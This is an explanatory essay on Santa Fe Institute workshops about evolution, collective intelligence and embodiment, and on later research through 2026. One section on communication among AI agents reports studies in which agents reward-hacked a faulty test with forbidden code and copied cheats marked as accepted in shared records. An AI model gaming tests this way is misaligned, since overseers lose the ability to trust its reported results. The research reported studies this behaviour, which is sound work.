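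Brooks's example was a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. This one produces an interesting structure only when the opposite edges of the grid are joined, so nobody could predict the structure from the rule alone. The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks drew in his talk, because a grid with joined edges is still a computation, and studying only the rule leaves out part of its description. In the discussion, Brooks narrowed his claim to say that people's favoured models of computation, such as the Turing machine, may not be the ones that best explain intelligence, but he did not propose a replacement.

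### Evolution with language models

The organisers ended with three proposals: scale up the existing methods, combine evolution with other kinds of machine learning, and simulate richer bodies and environments. Some participants doubted that scale would be enough, and one pointed out that no computer can run evolution for billions of years.

Combining methods has since had the clearest success. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that combines language models with evolutionary search. A programmer supplies an initial program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. The language model proposes changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the best programs go back into the population to be changed again. The model's changes replace random mutations and are more likely to make sense.

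*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale (2025)* reports new mathematical constructions from AlphaEvolve. Most of the programs in its population searched for a construction rather than describing it directly. This is a step away from the direct encoding that Miikkulainen and Forrest had criticised, though it is far simpler than the development of an animal. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search (2026)* used a similar open-source system to study how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern.

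The workshop's concern about diversity was also justified. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs (2026)* describes how AlphaEvolve can divide its population into "islands" that evolve separately. O'Reilly separated her competitors in a similar way. Even so, language models seem to push programs towards particular structures, according to *Mutation Without Variation (2026)*, which also cites an experiment in which competing populations started from varied points but converged on similar all-round strategies. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers (2026)* lists four other studies that found the same kind of narrowing.

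*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that successful runs made frequent small improvements, and that producing more novel candidates did not by itself lead to better results.

These systems are still not open-ended in Stanley's sense. As *AgentDiscover (2026)* points out, the language model in methods like AlphaEvolve only proposes candidates inside a fixed loop that people designed. AgentDiscover itself gives an AI agent control of the search, but a verifier still scores the answers. In both cases people choose the problem, as Stanley did when he chose mazes. This work shares a subject with the workshop, but it is unclear whether the workshop influenced any of it.

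The workshop's starting point also looks weaker. The general-purpose models of 2026 came mainly from training neural networks on human writing, without any simulated evolution. Evolution produced the people who wrote it, but developers could benefit from their writing without reproducing evolution's open-endedness.

### How groups pool information

The organisers of the workshop on collective intelligence used the term only for groups whose intelligence depends on their members' own ability to act or react. Copycat's small agents were one example, and most of the others were animals.

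Jessica Flack described how monkeys work out who would win a fight. Each monkey sees only some of the fights in its group, so its estimate is unreliable. When it judges another monkey to be stronger, it gives a visible signal of submission. The pattern of who signals to whom combines many partial memories into a better estimate of each animal's strength. The monkeys can then avoid needless, dangerous fights. If the signals show that a few animals are far stronger than the rest, those animals can also step in more confidently to break up other monkeys' conflicts. Flack added that the same kind of pooling can also produce collective stupidity.

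Cleotilde Gonzalez of Carnegie Mellon University studied people playing the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Pairs cooperated more when they knew more about how their choices affected each other, but cooperation fell as people interacted with more partners. Her explanation was that two people who keep meeting can build trust, while someone with many partners who changes strategy may next meet a partner who doesn't know what happened before. A participant suggested that remembering each partner separately might restore cooperation.

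Anna Dornhaus, a biologist at the University of Arizona, showed that the value of communication depends on the group. A bee can wait in the hive for news of food or go out and look. Large colonies gain more from waiting, because one of their many scouts is likely to find food quickly. Ants adjust how strongly they respond to scent trails. In some species a slightly stronger trail attracts far more ants, so nearly all of them converge on one source of food and can drive off competitors. Less dominant species respond more weakly, so the ants spread out and have somewhere else to go when stronger rivals arrive.

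### When a majority vote makes a group worse

James Marshall of the University of Sheffield compared decisions in brains, beehives and groups of robots. When a monkey judges which way most of the dots on a screen are moving, neurons that favour "left" and neurons that favour "right" inhibit each other. Theory suggested that honey bees choosing a new nest would need similar inhibition to balance speed against accuracy. Researchers then found it in a "stop signal" that discourages other bees from advertising a site. When two sites are equally good, it is best to notice the tie quickly and pick one at random, though Marshall had expected these contests to last longest.

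He also criticised Condorcet's jury theorem, a common argument for majority voting. According to the theorem, if people judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote is more accurate than one person, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. But there are two ways to be wrong, and one can be much worse than the other. For a meerkat on watch, missing a predator can be fatal, while a false alarm only briefly interrupts the group's foraging.

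Suppose each of three sentinels spots a predator with probability 0.4 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.05, independently of the others. A majority detects the predator with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. If the group reacts to any single alarm, it detects the predator with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784.

| Rule | Predators detected | False alarms when there is no predator |
|---|---|---|
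| One sentinel | 40% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 35.2% | about 0.7% |
| Any one of three | 78.4% | about 14.3% |

The majority misses more predators than a single sentinel does, even though the sentinels' errors are independent. Whether reacting to any alarm is worth the extra false alarms depends on how harmful a missed predator is compared with a needless break. If a predator is present on one watch in ten, reacting to any alarm beats the majority rule as long as a missed predator is more than about three times as harmful as a needless break. If predators appear on one watch in a hundred, a missed predator has to be about 31 times as harmful.

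Marshall's solution was a quorum, a set number of votes that may be above or below half. He showed that with the right quorum, a group does at least as well as its average member.

Marshall's last example used Kilobots, very simple mobile robots, which had to agree on the best of several sites. When they could communicate only with robots they met, they found the best site and kept track when it changed. When they could communicate with the whole group, they were much less likely to decide correctly. He attributed this to contact between different types of robot becoming more unequal as the group grows.

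### Communication among AI agents in 2026

Millhouse and colleagues concluded that designers of artificial collectives should not assume that unrestricted communication is desirable. Researchers have since tested groups of AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks) and found several ways shared information can harm the groups. This research is again related to the workshop by subject.

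Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Imitation was not the only cause, since 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when simply told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

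Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Cheating spread somewhat further when the links were random than when neighbours were also linked to each other. One would expect this difference from O'Reilly's work on separated competitors, but the experiment had little power to detect it. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

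More communication also helped. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating in the networks stayed at 12%, but their timing mattered. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

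In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different user but had to share a scarce resource. When the resource was a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could talk achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 7% for silent teams and 64% for a single agent acting for everyone. In a simulated clinic, however, silent Opus 5 teams did better than talking ones, 81% to 69.5%. The silent agents could still communicate indirectly through shared notes about patients, rather like insects using a scent trail. The study supports Dornhaus's view that the right amount of communication depends on the situation, and gives little support to a general rule that less is better.

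Some of the failures came from poor handling of messages. When agents arranged group orders and bookings, the user's special request nearly always reached the agent that completed the transaction, but that agent had the request in view when it did so in only 47–67% of cases. When the team made agents read their messages first, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the team simply reran them.

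As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything with the shared budget fell from 66% to 10%. This resembles Gonzalez's result only loosely, because her players chose to betray their partners, while most of these agents never acted.

Agents built on the same model can also fail together because they respond alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, nearly all the agents took the same road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

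In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine jobs were waiting, and the agents could choose option A, which had room for six, or option B, which had room for two. After they saw a shared record of an earlier success, every agent chose A in all 24 runs, so B's two places went unused. The researchers could account for the average loss by assuming that the agents chose independently but with the same probabilities. The agents did not need to imitate or persuade one another, because the same information led them all towards the same choice.

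## The workshop on bodies, language and AI, and what followed it (2022–2026)

The project's last workshop, which SFI held on Zoom from 12 to 15 April 2022, was about bodies and surroundings. Three terms used there are easy to confuse. *Embodiment* is the role of having a particular body in thinking and learning. A soft robot hand, for example, takes the shape of whatever it grips, so its controller has less to compute. *Situatedness* is the role of continuing interaction with an environment, as when a child turns a toy over to see the other side. *Grounding* is the connection between a symbol or word and the thing in the world that it stands for.

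Every AI system has a body in the trivial sense that it runs on a physical computer. In *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022) ask the harder question of whether a system can become robustly and generally competent by learning passively from large collections of data, without exploring or handling anything.

### Whether thought depends on the environment

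The philosopher Lisa Miracchi argued that nobody can fully explain thinking by describing the brain alone. She reasoned that what a person's mental states mean affects what the person does, as when someone takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain, and that this meaning depends partly on the person's surroundings. She concluded that an explanation of the person's behaviour has to include those surroundings.

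Suppose two species of frog have the same brain circuit, but one uses it to detect flies and the other ants. The same signal means "fly" in one species and "ant" in the other. AI researchers usually describe such a circuit without mentioning meaning, then add the meaning as an interpretation. Miracchi objected that meaning then explains nothing. In her view, an animal represents a fly through many mechanisms rather than a single signal. These mechanisms respond to feedback from the fly and take over from one another when one fails, so the fly itself is an active part of the process.

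Two participants replied that brain tissue has no meaning in itself but behaves as if meanings had effects, and that AI researchers face the problem of getting meaningless parts to do the same. Miracchi compared thinking to the control of body temperature, for which no single mechanism is necessary or sufficient. A biologist therefore has to describe how the whole system is organised and how it responds to the environment.

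The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued for a sharper distinction between thinking and behaviour. Some drugs block the signals from nerves to muscles and leave a patient temporarily paralysed but fully conscious, with little loss of mental ability. Aizawa concluded that interaction with the world can help people to think and learn, but that thinking does not consist of it. A participant added that people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, have written books by blinking.

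Miracchi and another participant answered that such exceptional cases do not show that the outside world is irrelevant to what a thought is about. The organisers noted a difficulty for her view, which seems to predict that locked-in patients would think less well. But these patients can still hear, so paralysis reduces their contact with the world without ending it. They also learned to think while they could move. Their cases therefore count against the claim that thinking needs constant bodily interaction, but they can't show whether a system that never had a body could learn to think. When someone asked Aizawa about GPT-3, he suggested that many AI systems may be using the wrong algorithms, but he did not say that they needed bodies.

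Part of the disagreement arose because "symbol grounding" refers to two different problems. One is what determines a symbol's meaning, and the other is how a symbol connects to perception and action. For example, a frog's evolutionary history may determine that its signal means "fly", but that does not explain how the signal makes the tongue move. The workshop's experiments were mainly about the second problem.

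### Evidence from infants and from words

The psychologist Linda Smith attached sensors to babies to record what they saw and heard, both in ordinary life and in experiments. At one to three months, babies mostly see faces, because they can do little more than move their eyes towards whatever is near. At eight to ten months they can crawl, but crawling keeps their heads down, so they mainly see things on or near the floor. At twelve to eighteen months they begin to walk and see much richer scenes that they have chosen themselves.

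Smith also recorded young children playing with unfamiliar objects beside their parents, then tested which names the children had learned. They learned a name more reliably if the object was close and in the centre of their view when the parent said it. Holding the object and keeping the head steady also helped. She concluded that babies' own behaviour creates good data for learning. The recordings can't fully separate the causes, though, since a child who finds an object interesting may both pick it up and remember its name. Smith thought separating them would be difficult and not very informative.

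A participant asked what would happen if researchers trained AI systems on these recordings. Smith said they had done so and that it improved learning. But she thought such a system might lack an infant's ability to generate the data it needs in a new situation. Others went further and argued that a learner has to intervene in the world to find out what causes what. Smith's work also suggests that the same ability can develop in more than one way, because blind children can use touch in place of sight.

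Louise Connell, who studies language and thought, tested how much of people's knowledge of words comes from the senses. She collected ratings of how strongly people associate each word with the different senses and parts of the body. She compared these ratings with statistics about which words occur together in text, to see which better predicted how similar people judge two words to be. The ratings were consistently useful, but the best predictor was always one of two models based on word statistics. The other model was among the worst.

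The result changed when people listed members of a category, such as pets. Word statistics better predicted the first answer, and the sensory ratings better predicted where later answers came in the list. Connell suggested that people use word associations as a shortcut and turn to sensory knowledge when the easy answers run out.

This evidence is correlational, but Daniel Casasanto of Cornell University cited experiments in which interfering with the brain's motor areas made it harder for people to understand related words. The philosopher Guy Dove said such explanations have a limit, since people easily talk about a "body" of scientists or a "family" of technologies, where the usual physical associations would only mislead them. The senses therefore seem to contribute to human understanding of words without accounting for all of it, but this does not settle what a machine would need to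 understand them.

### Whether a newspaper can fan a flame

The psychologist Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones, then a doctoral student, tested language models more directly by asking whether they recognised affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for a particular creature. For example, someone tired of blowing on coals can fan the flames with a newspaper but not with a rock. Glenberg hypothesised that people often work this out by imagining the action, using their experience of handling things.

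The published study, *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022), used 18 short scenarios that Glenberg and a colleague had written for an earlier experiment. In one, Erik has been wading in a lake and dries his feet with a shirt, a towel or his glasses, depending on the version. The original researchers had chosen the shirt and the glasses because an older program based on word statistics rated them equally unrelated to the rest of the story.

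The team measured each language model's surprisal for the word naming the object, which is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the word. For BERT and RoBERTa, two models that predict missing words, surprisal was no higher for the impossible objects than for the possible ones. For GPT-3, which is far larger, it was higher for the impossible ones. The team also asked 123 students to rate how sensible the sentences were. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variation in their ratings, whereas whether the action was possible explained 34%.

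Jones and colleagues thought that the models might lack innate concepts, deliberate reasoning or a working memory for intermediate steps, rather than a body. A workshop participant worried that GPT-3's training data had included the scenarios, and Jones said there was no way to know.

### The case for models trained on data

The computer scientist Percy Liang and the linguist Chris Potts, both of Stanford University, were more optimistic about foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Liang acknowledged that the models reproduced stereotypes and that an attacker could plant false information in their training data. But larger models and more varied data had already overcome many earlier limits, and he saw no reason in principle for this progress to stop.

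He gave the example of blind children, who often learn to use colour words surprisingly well because language contains so much information about which things have which colours. Liang also described models that learned to predict the steps of an activity, such as making a sandwich, from a series of pictures. Labelling the actions shortened training but did little to improve final performance, which suggests the models could infer most of the missing information.

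Potts saw no reason why a foundation model could not learn to understand language. He imagined a model given only records of chess games, without the rules or the results. He thought it could learn a great deal, though it might need some minimal reward to play well. He also proposed looking inside models for evidence of understanding. His team had found patterns of activity in BERT that represented particular features of the input, and in several cases these patterns affected one another in the same way as the features themselves.

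Several participants objected that an approach can work in principle and still require too many resources in practice. Others asked how a model could get data about things like its own emotional responses. Miracchi doubted that anyone could interpret a network's activity without considering its environment. The organisers pointed out that Liang's idea of "scaling up" was vague enough to include images, different kinds of network and even control of a robot. If models needed such changes, that would partly vindicate the supporters of embodiment.

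### Later tests of affordances

Language models have since improved greatly at this kind of task. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new problems so that models could not have memorised the answers. Each problem requires choosing a substitute for the usual tool. For example, to sweep a floor without a broom, one should choose a wig over a bucket or laundry detergent.

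| Solver | Four options in words | Nine options in words | Four options in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o, told to assess each option first | 86.0% | not tested | 83.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% | not tested |

In an earlier round, GPT-4o was at least 12 percentage points behind people when it could only give its choice, but about level with them when it assessed each option first. This fits the suggestion that the 2022 models lacked deliberate reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, had similarly said at the workshop that existing systems were good at fast, intuitive thinking but lacked the slow, step-by-step kind.

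One problem does support Glenberg's idea. When asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, 80% of people chose a ruler, but the GPT models nearly always rejected it as too blunt and tended to choose a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that, without handling such things, it may be hard to learn that a ruler is thin and hard enough to cut soft food. In the first round, 65% of people also said they had pictured the situation, so people and models may reach the same answers by different methods.

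The newer tests are less favourable to the models. In *AFFORDANCE20Q*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid the object's name. The player sees eight possible uses and can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface before choosing a use. People succeeded in 64.2% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 15 models, succeeded in 45.9%, and GPT-5 in 35.5%. The models were much better at choosing the right use when they knew what the object was, which suggests that they relied partly on remembered facts about familiar things.

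However, the game also tests how well a player asks questions. The models learned little after about the fifth question. In one game, a model had enough information by its third question to conclude that the object could pierce things, but it kept asking until it reached the limit. The human score came from only five people, and newer models now exist than those tested. *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (2026) reports that a more recent model, GPT-5.4, was right 81% of the time when it judged from images whether objects suited uses such as stacking or rolling. A model trained specifically on such images reached 98%, so training on the right data can make up much of the difference.

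Models also describe concepts differently from people. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that language alone was enough to learn much of what people know about the emotional side of words, but gave poor knowledge of sensation and movement. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 language models to repeat two psychological experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. All the models differed consistently from people, although the researchers found internal features related to sensation, inner states and social life in one family of models.

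### Robots that use large models

Since 2022, engineers have connected foundation models to robots. At first a language model wrote the plan and other software carried it out, but later systems used a single model to turn camera images into movements. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, argue that these robots are only "weakly embodied" because their behavior comes almost entirely from a huge model. The body is typically a simple arm with a two-fingered gripper, and its physical properties contribute little.

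At the workshop, the roboticist Nick Cheney had argued against designing bodies and controllers separately. When he evolved both in simulation, a few early body designs took over, because a new body was at a disadvantage until its controller adapted. He got better and more varied designs by changing bodies slowly and letting controllers adapt quickly.

Hoffmann and Patni also criticise the way robots learn. Many learn from recordings of a person controlling them remotely, so they don't choose their own actions and see the results. They compare this with a 1963 experiment on kittens raised in the dark. In each pair, one kitten walked around and moved a trolley carrying the other, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that had walked could later use vision to guide their movements, for instance to place a paw or avoid an apparent drop.

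The experiment supports Smith's view that learners benefit from producing their own data. Hoffmann and Patni acknowledge that the analogy with robots is imperfect, because a robot's recordings can include the commands that produced each movement, while the passive kittens had no equivalent. They mainly argue that passive learning is inefficient. The robots they discuss date from 2022 to 2024.

### Guessing, ability and understanding

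Participants in 2022 also complained that language models were "truthy", meaning that they produced plausible text whether or not it was true. One suggested reason was that the models have no stake in the world, since they do not suffer for acting on a false belief as a person might.

Leading models still guess, but some do it far more than others. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses on factual questions it can't answer correctly. The measure leaves out questions the model got right, so it is not an overall error rate. A model can lower its rate by declining more questions, which doesn't require a body, but learning when to decline doesn't necessarily make a model care about the truth.

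The same distinction applies to affordances. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that language models can learn what objects are for, mostly because people write about it, but leaves open whether a chair means anything to a model. On Miracchi's view, no test score could settle this, because meaning depends on how a system is connected to the world. Potts would look inside the model for a structure that matches the world. Someone who equates understanding with ability would say that models already understand much about everyday objects, with some gaps.

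The success of current models is also only partial evidence for passive learning. Developers now train them with rewards as well as on recorded text, which goes beyond the pure prediction the workshop debated. And AI agents that run programs and respond to the results are situated in a software environment, even though they have no bodies.

### What happened to the planned institute

There is no public record that SFI submitted a proposal for the institute the grant was meant to plan, or that the NSF funded one. The project's website, which SFI still maintained in late 2025, lists the workshops and reports but no institute. The NSF doesn't publish unsuccessful proposals, so SFI may have applied and been turned down.

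A later National Science Foundation (NSF) call for full institutes had a theme that would have suited the project well, "Neural and Cognitive Foundations of Artificial Intelligence". The NSF then funded a closely related institute at Columbia University. According to Columbia University's *AI Institute for Artificial and Natural Intelligence*, the institute's funding is $20 million from June 2023 to May 2028, with the US Department of Defense as a partner.

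### Later projects at SFI

Mitchell leads a working group called "The Nature of Intelligence" with John Krakauer, who had argued in 2021 that flexible behaviour does not always need an internal model. A gift from Daniel Tierney, an SFI trustee, funds the group. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Investigating the nature of intelligence* (2024), the group planned six meetings over three years and held the first from 19 to 23 August 2024. The participants discussed how comprehension differs from competence and how models of the world differ from automatic behaviour, two questions that the 2021 workshop had left open. Mitchell said afterwards that the meeting had brought out many areas of disagreement.

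The third meeting, from 31 March to 2 April 2026, was about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) reports that participants agreed that discussions of AGI often use a conception of intelligence that researchers on natural intelligence don't necessarily focus on. Mitchell said that high benchmark scores often don't hold up in the real world, and Krakauer added that art and science are hard to reduce to a set of tasks. AI systems have since made major mathematical discoveries, which are more than benchmark scores, though mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the result. The group planned to write a position paper.

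Jacob Foster, a speaker at the 2021 workshop, leads a second, much better-funded project on how partly independent parts combine into an intelligent whole. The research includes experiments on groups of people solving problems, studies of how humans and AI handle tasks, and work on xenobots, the small clusters of living cells that Bongard had presented in 2021. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded *Building Diverse Intelligences through Compositionality and Mechanism Design* with a grant of $1,749,983 to the University of California, Los Angeles, for October 2022 to September 2025, with SFI as the supporting institution. It then gave $1,157,767 to Indiana University to continue the work until August 2027.

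Mitchell's research on analogy at SFI became part of this project. The Santa Fe Institute's *AI Models of Conceptual Abstraction and Analogy-Making* (2023) describes a plan to develop the ideas behind Copycat and test the result on ARC and other puzzles. It lists three weaknesses of the original program: people had to build its network of concepts by hand, it could not find relevant past cases on its own, and its settings were complicated and somewhat arbitrary. The plan draws partly on an earlier design for combining Copycat's ideas with deep learning.

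Foster and Mitchell brought the project's leaders together at SFI on 19 and 20 March 2026. They planned to share three years of findings and "lay the groundwork for a more general theory" of how adaptive parts form intelligent systems, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Building Diverse Intelligences Through Compositionality and Mechanism Design* (2026). The first grant was meant to produce such a framework, so the general theory was still unfinished when the second grant began.
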